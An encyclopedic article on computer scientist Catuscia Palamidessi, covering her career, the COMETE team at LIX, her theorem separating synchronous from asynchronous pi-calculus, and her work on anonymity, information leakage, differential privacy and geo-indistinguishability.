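# Catuscia Palamidessi: her career from concurrency theory to privacy and fairness

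## Education, posts, editorial work and honours

Catuscia Palamidessi is an Italian computer scientist and a director of research at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. She became known for her work in concurrency theory, the mathematical study of processes that run at the same time and interact, and later began working on privacy and fairness in machine learning.

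### Pisa, Genova and Penn State

Palamidessi comes from Fucecchio, a town in Tuscany, and studied computer science at the University of Pisa. In *Curriculum Vitae of Catuscia Palamidessi*, Palamidessi (2023) dates her laurea, the Italian university degree, to 10 December 1982 and her doctorate to 7 October 1988. Giorgio Levi, who worked on logic programming, supervised the thesis. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by deriving what follows from them. In 2009 Palamidessi and her colleagues Moreno Falaschi and Maurizio Gabbrielli edited a volume in Levi's honour on logic programming and abstract interpretation, a way of working out properties of a program without running it.

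She was already working at Pisa when she received her doctorate. She was an assistant professor there from May 1988 to October 1992 and spent much of that time abroad, mostly at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. Her first stay at CWI, from March to August 1988, overlapped with the start of the Pisa post. She returned for June and July 1989, spent November and December at SICS, a computer science institute in Stockholm, and went back to CWI as a research scientist from August 1990 to November 1991. For the final year of that stay she also had a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Utrecht.

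Palamidessi became an associate professor at the University of Genova in November 1992 and a full professor there two years later. In January 1998 she moved to Pennsylvania State University, where she was a full professor of computer science and engineering until August 2002.

The meetings she organised give a fair idea of how her subject had shifted by then. In July 1991 she ran a workshop on concurrent logic programming, which applies Levi's kind of programming to processes that run in parallel. In 1997 and 1998 she co-organised EXPRESS, a workshop on expressiveness in concurrency, where researchers usually ask whether one language for concurrent processes can do everything that another can. Her best-known theorem is a result of this kind. It shows that in the pi-calculus, a small formal language for processes that run side by side and exchange messages over named channels, synchronous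 communication can express more than asynchronous communication.

### Inria, LIX and École polytechnique

Palamidessi moved to France in September 2002 as a director of research (*directeur de recherche*) at Inria's centre in Saclay, south-west of Paris. This is the upper of the two main ranks for career researchers in French public research bodies, above *chargé de recherche*, and is roughly equivalent to a full professorship without the teaching duties. Holders need not direct an institute or a department. Palamidessi joined at the second class (DR2) and later rose to the first (DR1). Her CV lists the lower grade as ending in December 2010 and the higher one as beginning in January 2010. One of those years must be a mistake, so she was promoted at the start of either 2010 or 2011.

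Inria does much of its research through project-teams, small groups that each have a leader and a research programme. A project-team has a limited life, and after some years its members have to propose a new project. Many project-teams, including Palamidessi's, sit inside a laboratory that belongs to other institutions. Her laboratory is LIX, the computer science laboratory of École polytechnique, an engineering school in Palaiseau. LIX stands for Laboratoire d'informatique de l'École polytechnique, with X as a longstanding nickname for the school, as École Polytechnique's *The Computer Science Laboratory* explains.

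École polytechnique opened LIX in 1988, and the laboratory became associated with the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, in 1990. Hcéres, the French agency that evaluates public research, gives these dates in its *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité LIX* (2025). The school and the CNRS run LIX as a joint research unit. *LIX Laboratoire d'Informatique de l'Ecole Polytechnique*, the laboratory's entry in RNSR, the French state's register of research units, lists a third parent body from 2020, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a grouping of engineering schools that includes École polytechnique. Inria is a partner of LIX with no share in its formal supervision, but it manages the building, and five of its project-teams work in the laboratory with the same standing as the other teams.

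The members of COMETE, Palamidessi's project-team at LIX, worked on one programme in one laboratory but belonged to different institutions. According to the team's slides for an evaluation visit in February 2009 (Comète, 2009), Palamidessi belonged to Inria, and Frank Valencia, the other permanent researcher, was a CNRS employee. Some of the doctoral students came under École polytechnique, one under Inria, and another under the CNRS and the defence procurement agency.

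According to RNSR, Palamidessi was deputy director of LIX from March 2010 to December 2015, while Olivier Bournez was director. Valencia became a deputy director the day after Palamidessi's term ended.

### COMETE

*Comète* is French for comet, and the team's name began as an abbreviation of Concurrence, Mobilité et Transactions (concurrency, mobility and transactions). RNSR's *COMETE Concurrence, Mobilité et Transactions* gives 2008 as the year of creation and Inria as the parent body. But Comète's *Activities related to ProNoBiS* (2006), a set of slides from May of that year, already lists a team of that name, made up of Palamidessi and Valencia along with a postdoctoral researcher, two doctoral students and an intern, with more people due to join. COMETE probably gained its formal status in 2008, since creation dates in the register seem to follow administrative steps. For example, the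 register gives 2005 as the start of LIX, which had opened seventeen years earlier.

Comète's first research programme was concurrency theory with security in mind. On an older, undated web page, the team said it worked on formal languages for mobile and distributed systems, which must stay dependable even when individual devices fail. The languages were to build on process calculi, the family of notations that includes the pi-calculus.

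The 2006 slides show the team changing subject. Palamidessi had developed a probabilistic version of the asynchronous pi-calculus to make up for what the asynchronous language cannot express. By 2006 she and her doctoral student Kostas Chatzikokolakis were using it to specify security protocols, including protocols for anonymity. Anonymity protocols often rely on random choices to hide who sent a message, but an observer may still be able to guess the sender with some probability of being right. Because the calculus already included probabilities, it was a natural choice for studying how good that guess could be.

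The team has kept its old short name, although the initials no longer match its present full name, Privacy, Fairness and Robustness in Information Management. Hcéres lists three lines of research: privacy and ethical AI, quantitative information flow (measuring how much a system reveals about its secrets), and bias and polarisation in social networks.

COMETE has always been a small team. In 2009 it had two permanent researchers, one postdoctoral researcher and six doctoral students. At the end of 2023, Hcéres counted 14 people: three permanent researchers (one director of research and two at the lower rank), five postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and two support staff.

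The Hcéres committee, which reviewed the six years to the end of 2023, placed the team's work on the foundations of security and privacy at world level and rated its reputation exceptional. It cited an academy prize for Palamidessi, a large European grant, and two "test of time" awards, which conferences give to older papers that have proved their worth. The results it singled out included a theorem on the trade-off that a fairness condition imposes in machine learning and a study of how confirmation bias affects polarisation in social networks. Only one of the 25 doctoral students the team supervised in those years gave up, whereas the group of LIX teams to which COMETE belongs had a dropout rate of 18 per cent.

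The committee's reservations are mostly about the team's size and cohesion. It found that the three lines of research do not interact, which makes the team's profile hard to read, and that the group is too small to take on projects that need a critical mass of people. It noted partnerships with companies such as Orange and Bosch, but within consortia that others led. It rated the team's reputation "exceptional" in the summary but only "very good" in the detailed pages, where it remarked that members had few invitations to speak at the major conferences, apart from CONCUR 2020.

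Earlier evaluators had asked whether it made sense to keep such small teams in a joint unit, given the strain that any departure would cause. The 2025 committee answered that COMETE had done excellent work at its size, with support from LIX and Inria, and advised it to attract young researchers and grow. The earlier concern still partly applies. The committee credited the team's standing to "a researcher of world rank", who in context can only be Palamidessi, and a team with a single senior researcher is vulnerable if she leaves or retires.

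Official records conflict on whether COMETE still exists. RNSR lists it as closed in an entry dated 11 December 2024, which gives no closing date or successor. Five months later, Hcéres published its assessment of a working team led by Palamidessi, with advice on whom to recruit. Most likely, the closed entry, which uses the original name, refers to the project-team in its 2008 form, and the group continued after that administrative unit ended. Project-teams do reach the end of their terms, but this explanation is an inference that later records do not confirm. The register's entry for LIX, dated 8 October 2026, still includes the closed unit among the laboratory's components. It lists newer teams in quantum computing and cryptography separately, but has no entry under COMETE's present name.

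IP Paris' undated page *Group Comète* names Palamidessi as the team's contact person. It lists papers from 2024 next to a description of the team that dates from its process-calculus days, so nobody seems to have revised it carefully. The last dated document that shows her leading an active COMETE is therefore the Hcéres report of May 2025. It is uncertain whether the team still exists in late 2026 and, if so, who leads it. The LIX entry does not show a new office for her. Damien Rohmer has directed the laboratory since April 2025, and her name does not appear among its officers after 2015.

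### Journals, conferences and advisory boards

Palamidessi's change of field is easiest to see in the journal editorial boards she joined. The table lists a selection. "From" means that she still held the seat on 1 February 2023, when her CV ends.

| Journal | Years on the board | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Functional and Logic Programming* | 1995–2008 | Programming languages |
| *Journal of Logic Programming* | 1998–2000 (advisory) | Logic programming |
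| *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming* | 2000–2011 (advisory to 2004) | Logic programming |
| *Electronic Notes of Theoretical Computer Science* | from 2000 | Theory |
| *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* | from 2006 | Theory |
| *Acta Informatica* | from 2015 | Theory |
| *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* | 2017–2020, 2021–2022 | Privacy |
| *Journal of Computer Security* | from 2019 | Security |
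| *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* | from 2020 | Security |
| *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security* | from 2022 | Privacy and security |

These appointments lag behind the research. Palamidessi was working on anonymity protocols by 2006 and co-organised a workshop on security in concurrency in 2007, but the first privacy journal on the list comes ten years later. Some delay is to be expected, since editors pick people who are already known in the field.

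Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the chair of a programme committee leads the group that selects the papers. Palamidessi chaired the programme committee of CONCUR 2000, the main conference on concurrency theory, and co-chaired the conference itself, which met in State College, Penn State's home town. She was still involved in logic programming in 2003, when she chaired its international conference, ICLP, in Mumbai. In 2005 she chaired Track B of ICALP, a broad European conference on theoretical computer science, in Lisbon.

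The first security meeting in the list of those she chaired is Theory of Security and Applications, in 2011. In November 2012 she co-organised a seminar on quantitative security analysis at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In February 2023 she co-organised a workshop on privacy-preserving AI in Washington.

She remained active in theory while working on privacy. In July 2015 she was programme chair of LICS, the leading conference on logic in computer science, in Kyoto. She joined the board of *TheoretiCS*, a new open-access journal of theory, in 2021. In 2022 she became chair of SIGLOG, the special interest group on logic and computation of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), after eight years on its executive committee. The only earlier subject she left was logic programming, and her last seat on one of its journals ended in 2011.

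Nearly all her advisory posts are in security. She sat on the scientific advisory board of ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, from 2019 to 2022. In 2019 she also joined the scientific advisory board of CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Since 2021 she has held a post at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, which Palamidessi describes as a seat on the board of trustees, though a short biography on the LIX website lists her as a member of an advisory board.

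That biography is undated but mentions a 2022 prize, so it is at most a few years old. It lists her as chair of SIGLOG, with more than 250 publications and service on over 130 programme committees. Its wording on CISPA and IMDEA is too loose to show whether those posts continued. None of this establishes which of the open-ended posts she has kept through 2026.

### The 2022 Grand Prix and other awards

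In 2022 Palamidessi won the Grand Prix Inria – Académie des sciences, worth €25,000. The prize goes to a scientist at a French institution, or an emeritus member of one, for an exceptional contribution to computer science and mathematics. It dates from 2013 and is the largest of three awards that Inria and the French academy of sciences give jointly. Earlier winners include Xavier Leroy in 2018 and Pierre-Louis Curien in 2020.

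The Académie des sciences (2022) described Palamidessi's research as the application of mathematical and logical methods to computer science, and its citation listed her work in roughly chronological order. It began with her results in concurrency theory that separate synchronous from asynchronous communication, followed by her variant of differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data alters the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Her variant led to geo-indistinguishability, which makes a person's location hard to distinguish from nearby places, with weaker protection as the distance grows. The citation ended with her more recent work on the ethics of artificial intelligence, particularly fairness and the control of information leaks in machine learning.

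That account mentions the general theory of how to measure a leak, a large body of work, only through its use in machine learning. Yet Palamidessi and five co-authors had received the US National Security Agency's award for the best scientific cybersecurity paper of 2014 for their work on this theory. She also received Inria's bonus for scientific excellence for three consecutive periods, in 2009, 2013 and 2017, and an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for HYPATIA, a five-year project on privacy and utility that began in October 2019.

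## Her proof that synchronous communication can express more than asynchronous

Palamidessi worked on logic programming before she came to the pi-calculus, and was already asking how to compare languages. The earliest journal article in *List of Publications of Catuscia Palamidessi* (2023) is a 1984 paper with Moreno Falaschi and Giorgio Levi on a logic for synchronisation. Around 1990 she worked with Frank de Boer and others on the semantics of concurrent logic languages, and later on concurrent constraint languages, in which processes share a store of facts and either add to it or wait until it implies a particular fact. Such languages came in many versions that differed by an operator or two, and it was not obvious which differences mattered. In 1994 de Boer and Palamidessi published "Embedding as a Tool for Language Comparison". An embedding, or encoding, translates one language into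 another while preserving behaviour in some stated sense. She was at Genova when she applied this approach to the pi-calculus.

### The pi-calculus and mixed choice

Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker published the pi-calculus in 1992. In its notation, the process x̄.P sends on channel x and then continues as P, while x.P waits to receive on x before continuing as P. P | Q runs two processes side by side. P + Q offers a choice, and taking one branch discards the other. The messages (omitted from this notation) are channel names, so two processes that initially share no channel can acquire one.

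Communication in this calculus is synchronous, so x̄.P cannot continue as P until another process receives on x. Palamidessi compared this to the telephone, and asynchronous communication to e-mail. In the asynchronous pi-calculus, which Kohei Honda and Mario Tokoro proposed in 1991 and Gérard Boudol proposed independently, nothing can follow an output. A programmer can only write x̄ | P, where P runs without waiting for the message to be received and gets no direct notification when it is. The asynchronous calculus also has no choice operator.

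Asynchronous communication is easier to implement on separate machines, and by the mid-1990s it seemed to lose surprisingly little expressive power. Boudol reproduced the sender's wait by having the receiver return an acknowledgement, and Honda and Tokoro found a more compact method in which the receiver takes the first step. Uwe Nestmann and Benjamin Pierce then encoded choices between inputs, such as x.P + y.Q. Mixed choice was the main case still open when Palamidessi took up the question in *Comparing the Expressive Power of the Synchronous and the Asynchronous π-calculus* (1997). In a mixed choice such as x̄.P + y.Q, a process offers either to send on x or to receive on y, and commits to whichever exchange happens first.

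### The theorem and its two conditions

Palamidessi proved that no uniform encoding of the pi-calculus with mixed choice into the asynchronous pi-calculus preserves a reasonable semantics. She refined the definitions of "uniform" and "reasonable" in the 2003 journal version.

An encoding ⟦·⟧ is uniform if it meets two requirements:

- ⟦P | Q⟧ = ⟦P⟧ | ⟦Q⟧. Two processes in parallel become two processes in parallel, with no coordinator added between them.
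- For every permutation σ of the source language's names there is a permutation θ of the target language's names such that ⟦σ(P)⟧ = θ(⟦P⟧). The two permutations must agree on the names that serve as process identifiers. The translation therefore cannot depend on what a channel happens to be called.

In 1997 she required the same permutation on both sides of the second equation. She later judged this too strong because it causes problems for translations that introduce new names. Iain Phillips and Maria Grazia Vigliotti pointed out that the clause about identifiers was necessary.

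The encoding has to preserve a "reasonable" semantics, or notion of behaviour. A maximal computation is a run that either goes on forever or stops because no step is left. A semantics is reasonable if it distinguishes process P from process Q whenever some maximal computation of P has observable actions that differ from those of every maximal computation of Q. In the proof, the observable actions are messages on one special channel to the outside world. Requiring a reasonable semantics excludes any that ignores infinite silent loops. Otherwise, an encoding that could guess and backtrack forever could still count as correct.

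### Electing a leader

To show that no translation exists, Palamidessi looked for a task that processes can perform only with mixed choice. She adapted leader election from Luc Bougé, who had used it in 1988 to separate two versions of CSP, an older language for communicating processes. In leader election, a group of processes must agree on one member, and every process must announce that member's number to the outside world. They must succeed no matter which of the possible steps the scheduler picks at each point.

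Election is difficult in a symmetric network, where all the processes run the same code up to a renaming of channels and numbers. Two processes with mixed choice can still manage it. They share two private channels, x and y:

P₀ = x̄.(announce 0) + y.(announce 1)

P₁ = ȳ.(announce 1) + x.(announce 0)

Swapping 0 with 1 and x with y turns P₀ into P₁, so neither has an advantage at the start. Only two exchanges are possible. If P₀ sends on x and P₁ receives, both discard their other branch and announce 0. If P₁ sends on y and P₀ receives, both announce 1. The scheduler can pick the winner but cannot prevent a decision, because a single exchange commits both processes at once.

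Suppose now that each process has to make its two offers in parallel:

P₀ = x̄.(announce 0) | y.(announce 1)

P₁ = ȳ.(announce 1) | x.(announce 0)

After an exchange on x, both processes announce 0. But the offers on y are still open, so the scheduler can also allow an exchange on y, after which both processes announce 1 and the network has elected two leaders.

More elaborate code fails too. If a process without mixed choice can both send and receive, the two offers must belong to separate parallel parts, since no single choice may contain both. Taking one offer therefore leaves the other available, and the process reaches the same state in either order. Palamidessi proved this as a lemma, and the rest of the proof depends on it. If P₀ sends a message to P₁, then by symmetry P₁ could have sent the mirror-image message to P₀, and by the lemma it still can. The scheduler makes that the next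 step, and the two processes are mirror images again.

Neither process can safely announce a winner while the symmetry lasts. If P₀ could announce 0, then P₁ could announce 1, and the network would have conflicting results. The scheduler can keep restoring the symmetry forever, which gives an infinite run with no leader. In a larger network, it repeats each exchange around the whole group until every process has made the corresponding move. A small change to the construction gives every process its turn, so the scheduler does not need to starve any of them.

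The theorem about encodings follows quickly. A uniform encoding keeps a symmetric network symmetric. If it also preserves a reasonable semantics, the translated network must still elect a leader, which is impossible.

The same method separates the pi-calculus from CCS, Milner's earlier calculus, in which processes cannot send channels to each other. Palamidessi took four processes in a ring, where opposite members share no channel. In the pi-calculus, they first pass private channel names around the ring until every process can reach every other, and then compete through mixed choice. CCS processes cannot create the missing links, so opposite members cannot break their tie. This result also requires that an encoding not connect processes that had no channel in common. Peng Wu found a mistake in an early version of the four-process algorithm, which miscounted the rivals that a process had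 beaten. Palamidessi corrected it, and Wu later used a verification program to check a version for rings of any size.

### Where the boundary lies

The 1997 theorem compared the two ends of a range of languages. Between them is separate choice, where a process may choose among several outputs or among several inputs but may not mix the two. Nestmann responded within the year in *What is a 'Good' Encoding of Guarded Choice?* (1997), and the work led to an encoding of separate choice into the asynchronous calculus. His protocol gives senders and receivers different roles, and symmetry causes no trouble because one partner can only send and the other can only receive. In the journal version of her paper, Palamidessi proved directly that the gap lies between separate and mixed choice.

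| Feature added to the asynchronous calculus | Example | Uniform and reasonable encoding? | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting after an output | x̄.P | Yes | Boudol; Honda and Tokoro |
| Choice among inputs | x.P + y.Q | Yes | Nestmann and Pierce |
| Separate choice | x̄.P + ȳ.Q | Yes | Nestmann |
| Mixed choice | x̄.P + y.Q | No | Palamidessi |

Synchronous communication gets its extra power from combining the sender's wait with mixed choice, so that two processes can make a decision together in one step. The asynchronous calculus can imitate the wait alone, so the usual summary, that synchronous communication can express more than asynchronous, is a little loose.

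One of Nestmann and Pierce's two encodings for inputs matches the original under a strict equivalence but can loop forever. The other never introduces such loops, but is correct only under a looser equivalence called coupled simulation. Palamidessi relied on the loop-free encoding because, in her view, a translation used to compare expressive power should not introduce infinite loops. Nestmann and Pierce's paper later won a CONCUR Test-of-Time Award. *CONCUR test-of-time award for the period 1994–97 interview with uwe nestmann* (Yoshida, Barwell and Ferreira, 2022) lists Palamidessi among the jurors.

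### Are the conditions too strict?

Most of the later debate is about the requirement that ⟦P | Q⟧ = ⟦P⟧ | ⟦Q⟧. Palamidessi showed that the impossibility disappears if an encoding may place the two translated processes in any fixed context, so that ⟦P | Q⟧ = C[⟦P⟧, ⟦Q⟧]. The context can then contain a monitor process that communicates with both and settles their choices for them. A network of many processes becomes a tree with the original processes as leaves and monitors at the branching points. She objected that this implementation is centralised, while her question was about processes that have to coordinate without central control.

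Daniele Gorla considered the requirement too strict for a general definition of a good encoding. In 2010 he proposed five criteria that require only a weak form of compositionality, like the one with the context C. In *On the Validity of Encodings of the Synchronous in the Asynchronous π-calculus* (2018), van Glabbeek describes Gorla's definition as widely accepted and notes that earlier results often used incompatible criteria.

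Gorla had also found a shorter proof of the separation that does not use elections. The proof uses a process that offers to send or receive on the same channel, x̄ + x. One copy alone cannot move, but two copies in parallel can communicate. Suppose that its translation without mixed choice also cannot move alone. When two copies of the translation communicate, one sends and the other receives on some channel. The copies are identical, so each must be able to do both, and without mixed choice the two offers must be in parallel parts. A single copy could then communicate with itself, contrary to the assumption. This proof too relies on the strict treatment of parallel composition, because it runs two translated copies side by side with nothing between them.

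In *Breaking symmetries*, Peters and Nestmann (2014) examined how much the impossibility depends on each condition. They derived it under several definitions of "reasonable", but once they dropped the strict rule for parallel composition, they could encode mixed choice into the asynchronous calculus. Their encoding has no single coordinator for the whole network. A context with two slots has a left and a right side, which the translation can use to break ties locally, wherever two processes meet. In a companion work, *Is it a "Good" Encoding of Mixed Choice?* (2012), they argued that a similar encoding meets Gorla's criteria, and proposed a separate test of whether a translation keeps a network as distributed as it was. Their encoding relies on an operator that compares names, and they did not know whether it would work without one.

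Peters and Nestmann also proved, without referring to encodings, that symmetric networks can break their initial symmetry with mixed choice but are not guaranteed to do so with separate choice. This part of Palamidessi's result therefore does not depend on what counts as a good translation. It also means that every encoding of mixed choice has to introduce the asymmetry itself. A compiler writer may be happy to favour the left-hand process, but an engineer who wants identical devices to run identical code has good reason to keep Palamidessi's condition.

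### Breaking ties with coin tosses

The impossibility proof assumes that a process will repeat whatever its mirror image has just done, which no longer holds if the processes can toss coins. Suppose two people have to choose a leader by e-mail and keep sending each other identical messages. If each tosses a coin and sends the result, whoever tossed heads can become leader as soon as the results differ. The chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and it shrinks towards zero as they continue.

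Palamidessi and Oltea Mihaela Herescu, who worked with her at Penn State, added random choice to the asynchronous π-calculus in *Probabilistic asynchronous π-calculus* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2000). They gave each branch of a choice a probability and required it to begin with an input or a silent step. Processes make the random choices, and a separate scheduler decides which process moves next. They treated the scheduler as an opponent that can use the whole history of the run, including the results of past random choices, but cannot control the next one. They wrote a symmetric election algorithm in this calculus and proved that it elects a leader with probability 1 under every scheduler.

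Palamidessi and Herescu then went from solving one task to encoding the whole language in *A Randomized Distributed Encoding of the Pi-Calculus with Mixed Choice* (2002), and a full journal version followed in 2005. Palamidessi's lecture slides *Probabilistic Methods in Concurrency* (2004) explain the construction. Each mixed choice becomes a lock and a set of parallel processes, one for each branch. To communicate, a receiving branch must obtain both its own lock and its partner's. The first to hold both makes the exchange, and the other branches of the two choices are discarded.

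This is a version of the dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers around a table need two forks to eat and each fork lies between two neighbours. In the encoding, the receiving branches are the philosophers and the locks are the forks. In Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin's well-known randomised solution, each philosopher picks a first fork at random, waits for it, and puts it down to choose again if the second fork is taken. But more than two branches may compete for a lock, and the slides show that a hostile scheduler can then keep the algorithm looping with positive probability. The remedy is to give each fork one token and require a philosopher to hold a token before competing. This limits who competes at any moment and leaves only arrangements that the original algorithm can handle.

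The encoding satisfies ⟦P | Q⟧ = ⟦P⟧ | ⟦Q⟧ and respects the renaming of channels, so it keeps both parts of uniformity, but its correctness is probabilistic. The slides define the guarantee using tests, which are processes that interact with P and report success. P must pass a test O if and only if ⟦P⟧ passes ⟦O⟧ with probability 1. According to *A randomized encoding of the pi-calculus with mixed choice* (2005), this holds under any "proper adversary", a scheduler from a restricted class, and requires no assumption about the relative speed of the processes. An earlier randomised implementation of CSP, by Nissim Francez and Michael Rodeh, was not robust against hostile scheduling.

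Probability 1 is weaker than certainty because runs in which the coin tosses never lead to a decision still exist, although their total probability is zero. The guarantee by itself also sets no limit on how long an exchange may take. The encoding therefore does not conflict with the 1997 theorem, which concerns exact encodings. Probabilistic translations also need their own quality criteria, and Schmitt and Peters (2023), in *Probabilistic Operational Correspondence (Technical Report)*, proposed three versions of one of the standard criteria for this setting. The encoding was the start of Palamidessi's work with probability, which continued in her research on anonymity protocols.

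## Measuring information leaks and protecting location data

The probabilistic pi-calculus, which Palamidessi and Herescu had used to encode mixed choice, also suits anonymity protocols because it combines coin tosses with a scheduler. The random choices in these protocols have known probabilities, but other events, such as which user wants to send a message, may not. Palamidessi and Kostas Chatzikokolakis modelled both kinds of event with probabilistic automata, the kind of model that also defines the calculus's semantics, and studied how much an observer could infer.

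### Anonymity protocols

Their main example was Crowds, a system for anonymous web browsing that Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin published in 1998. A user who wants a web page passes the request to a random member of a group. That member tosses a biased coin to decide whether to deliver the request to the server or pass it to another random member, who does the same. The server cannot tell who made the request. A corrupt member can learn more, because the originator always handles the request first and is therefore the person most likely to have sent it to that member.

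Reiter and Rubin wanted Crowds to provide at least "probable innocence", meaning that whoever passes a request to a corrupt member seems no more likely than not to have originated it. In *Probable Innocence Revisited*, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2005) showed that neither of two earlier formal definitions of this idea works in general. Reiter and Rubin's definition requires that when a request reaches a corrupt member, the chance that it came straight from its originator is at most 1/2. This condition can hold even if one user sits behind a firewall that lets requests out but not in, yet a corrupt member who receives a request from that user knows for certain who made it. Joseph Halpern and Kevin O'Neill instead required that the attacker never be more than 50 per cent sure that any particular user made the request. No protocol can guarantee that, since an attacker who knows someone's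 habits may be 99 per cent sure before the protocol runs.

The new definition compares users in pairs. Let p(o | i) be the probability that the attacker observes o when user i is the originator. A protocol with n users has probable innocence if, for every observation o and all users i and j,

p(o | i) ≤ (n − 1) · p(o | j).

If all n users are equally likely at first, the odds on any one of them are 1 to n − 1. An observation can multiply those odds by at most n − 1, so they can rise no higher than even. This condition depends only on the protocol, not on how often each person uses it.

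Repetition breaks this guarantee. In a group of three, suppose an observation has probability 1/2 for one user and 1/4 for each of the others. The ratio is 2, which the definition allows. If the attacker makes the same observation twice, the probabilities become 1/4 and 1/16, and the ratio of 4 is too high. Attackers in Crowds can force such repetitions by breaking a path so that the user must build a new one. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi proved that a protocol keeps probable innocence under unlimited repetition only if each observation has the same probability for every user.

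### Protocols as noisy channels

A protocol that turns a secret into an observation is like a noisy telephone line that turns a sent message into a received one. In *Anonymity Protocols as Noisy Channels*, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Panangaden (2008) described a protocol by a matrix that gives the probability of each observation (column) given each secret (row). They measured the loss of anonymity by the channel's capacity, which is the largest reduction in the attacker's uncertainty, in bits, over all possible initial probabilities of the secrets. The capacity is zero exactly when all the rows are the same. Some protocols must reveal information, such as the vote count in an election, so they also defined a conditional capacity that excludes intended disclosures.

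They tested the idea on David Chaum's dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers want to know whether one of them or their master paid for dinner, without finding out which cryptographer it was. Each tosses a coin that only they and their right-hand neighbour can see. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see agree, and a cryptographer who paid says the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "disagree" announcements means a cryptographer paid. With fair coins, the four possible combinations of announcements in that case each have probability 1/4, whoever paid, so the conditional capacity is zero. If the coins land heads 70 per cent of the time, the combination in which only the first cryptographer says "disagree" has probability 0.37 if that person paid and 0.21 if another cryptographer did. If the coins always land the same way, the announcements identify the cryptographer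 who paid.

### Leakage as a better chance of guessing

Quantitative information flow, the general theory of information leaks, can measure a leak by comparing an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the output. Capacity in bits does not directly give this chance.

Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a system reports it truthfully with probability 3/4. Before the report, any guess is right with probability 1/2. Afterwards, the best guess is the reported value, which is right with probability 3/4. The additive leakage is the difference between these probabilities, 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and the multiplicative leakage is their ratio, (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5.

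Counting only correct guesses can miss useful information. For example, a cancer test might be positive for 90 per cent of people with cancer and 7 per cent of people without it. If 1 person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess even after a positive result, so the leakage by this measure is zero. Palamidessi and colleagues had therefore introduced gain functions, which set how much the attacker gains from each guess for each possible secret. If correctly guessing "cancer" is worth 1 and correctly guessing "no cancer" is worth 1/124, the test multiplies the attacker's expected gain by 1.83. Other gain functions can reward a guess that is nearly right, or penalise a wrong one.

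In 2014, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues showed in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that ratios can mislead too. Their example is a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one password. For an attacker who wants the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so the ratio doesn't distinguish the harmless leak from the serious one, but subtracting the chance before the leak from the chance after it does.

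A system's designer seldom knows the attacker's prior (the probabilities the attacker assigns to the secrets beforehand) or gain function. The paper therefore analyzed the worst-case leakage when one or both are unknown. For additive leakage, it limited how much the gains from a given guess can vary, because larger gains could otherwise make the leakage arbitrarily large.

| What the designer knows | Worst multiplicative leakage | Worst additive leakage |
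|---|---|---|
| The prior | Add up the largest entry in each column of the matrix | Computable in time proportional to the size of the matrix |
| The gain function | No efficient general method known | NP-complete to decide, even when only exact guesses count |
| Neither | Add up the largest entry in each column | A simpler optimisation problem, but no general formula |

"NP-complete" means that there is probably no efficient method. The fast additive method treats probability as piles of earth and calculates the work needed to move the attacker's prior to the beliefs that each output would produce. For the noisy bit, the largest entries in the two columns sum to 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, so no prior or gain function can raise the ratio above 1.5, the value in the example.

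Another result covers secrets that the system never handles. Cynthia Dwork had pointed out that someone who knows Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Alvim and colleagues proved that the worst-case leak through any such correlation is no greater than the worst-case leak of the system itself. The bound is useful because designers cannot foresee which correlations people will discover.

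This paper won the US National Security Agency's award from among 50 nominations, according to NSA's *3rd Annual Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winners*. Its measures work even when little is known about the attacker, a strength highlighted in NSA's *3rd Annual Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Awards Ceremony*.

### Differential privacy, with and without distance

Dwork's example means that no useful database can stop people from learning things about an individual. Differential privacy sets a more modest goal. For any databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any result v,

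P(v | D) ≤ e^ε · P(v | D′).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The database owner usually provides this protection by adding random noise to each answer, but people must trust the owner with their true data. Local differential privacy removes the need for that trust, because each person randomises their own data before sending it. The bound then applies to any two values x and x′ that the person might have, and any report y: P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′).

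The noisy bit satisfies the local form. A report of 1 has probability 3/4 if the secret is 1 and 1/4 if it is 0, so the ratio is 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Whatever the collector believed beforehand, the report changes the odds by at most a factor of 3. Probable innocence is a bound of the same type, with n − 1 in place of e^ε. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi had already noticed that it resembles a condition Alexandre Evfimievski and colleagues proposed for data mining in 2003.

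Local differential privacy gives every pair of values the same protection, which is too strict for locations. A report from Paris would have to be almost as likely if the user were in London, and no restaurant finder could work with that. Palamidessi's group let the bound grow with the distance d(x, x′) between two secrets:

P(y | x) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P(y | x′).

Ordinary differential privacy is the case where the distance d counts the people whose data differ. If any two different values are at distance 1, the result is local differential privacy. Other researchers had already used distances in this way to analyse programs and define fairness. The group's contribution was to work out what the guarantee means for different distances and to apply it to maps.

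### Geo-indistinguishability

Geo-indistinguishability is this bound with d as the straight-line distance between two places. Palamidessi developed it with Miguel Andrés, Nicolás Bordenabe and Chatzikokolakis, and presented it with them at a computer security conference in Berlin in November 2013. In *Geo-Indistinguishability*, Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) used the example of someone at the café Les Deux Magots in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants without revealing their exact position.

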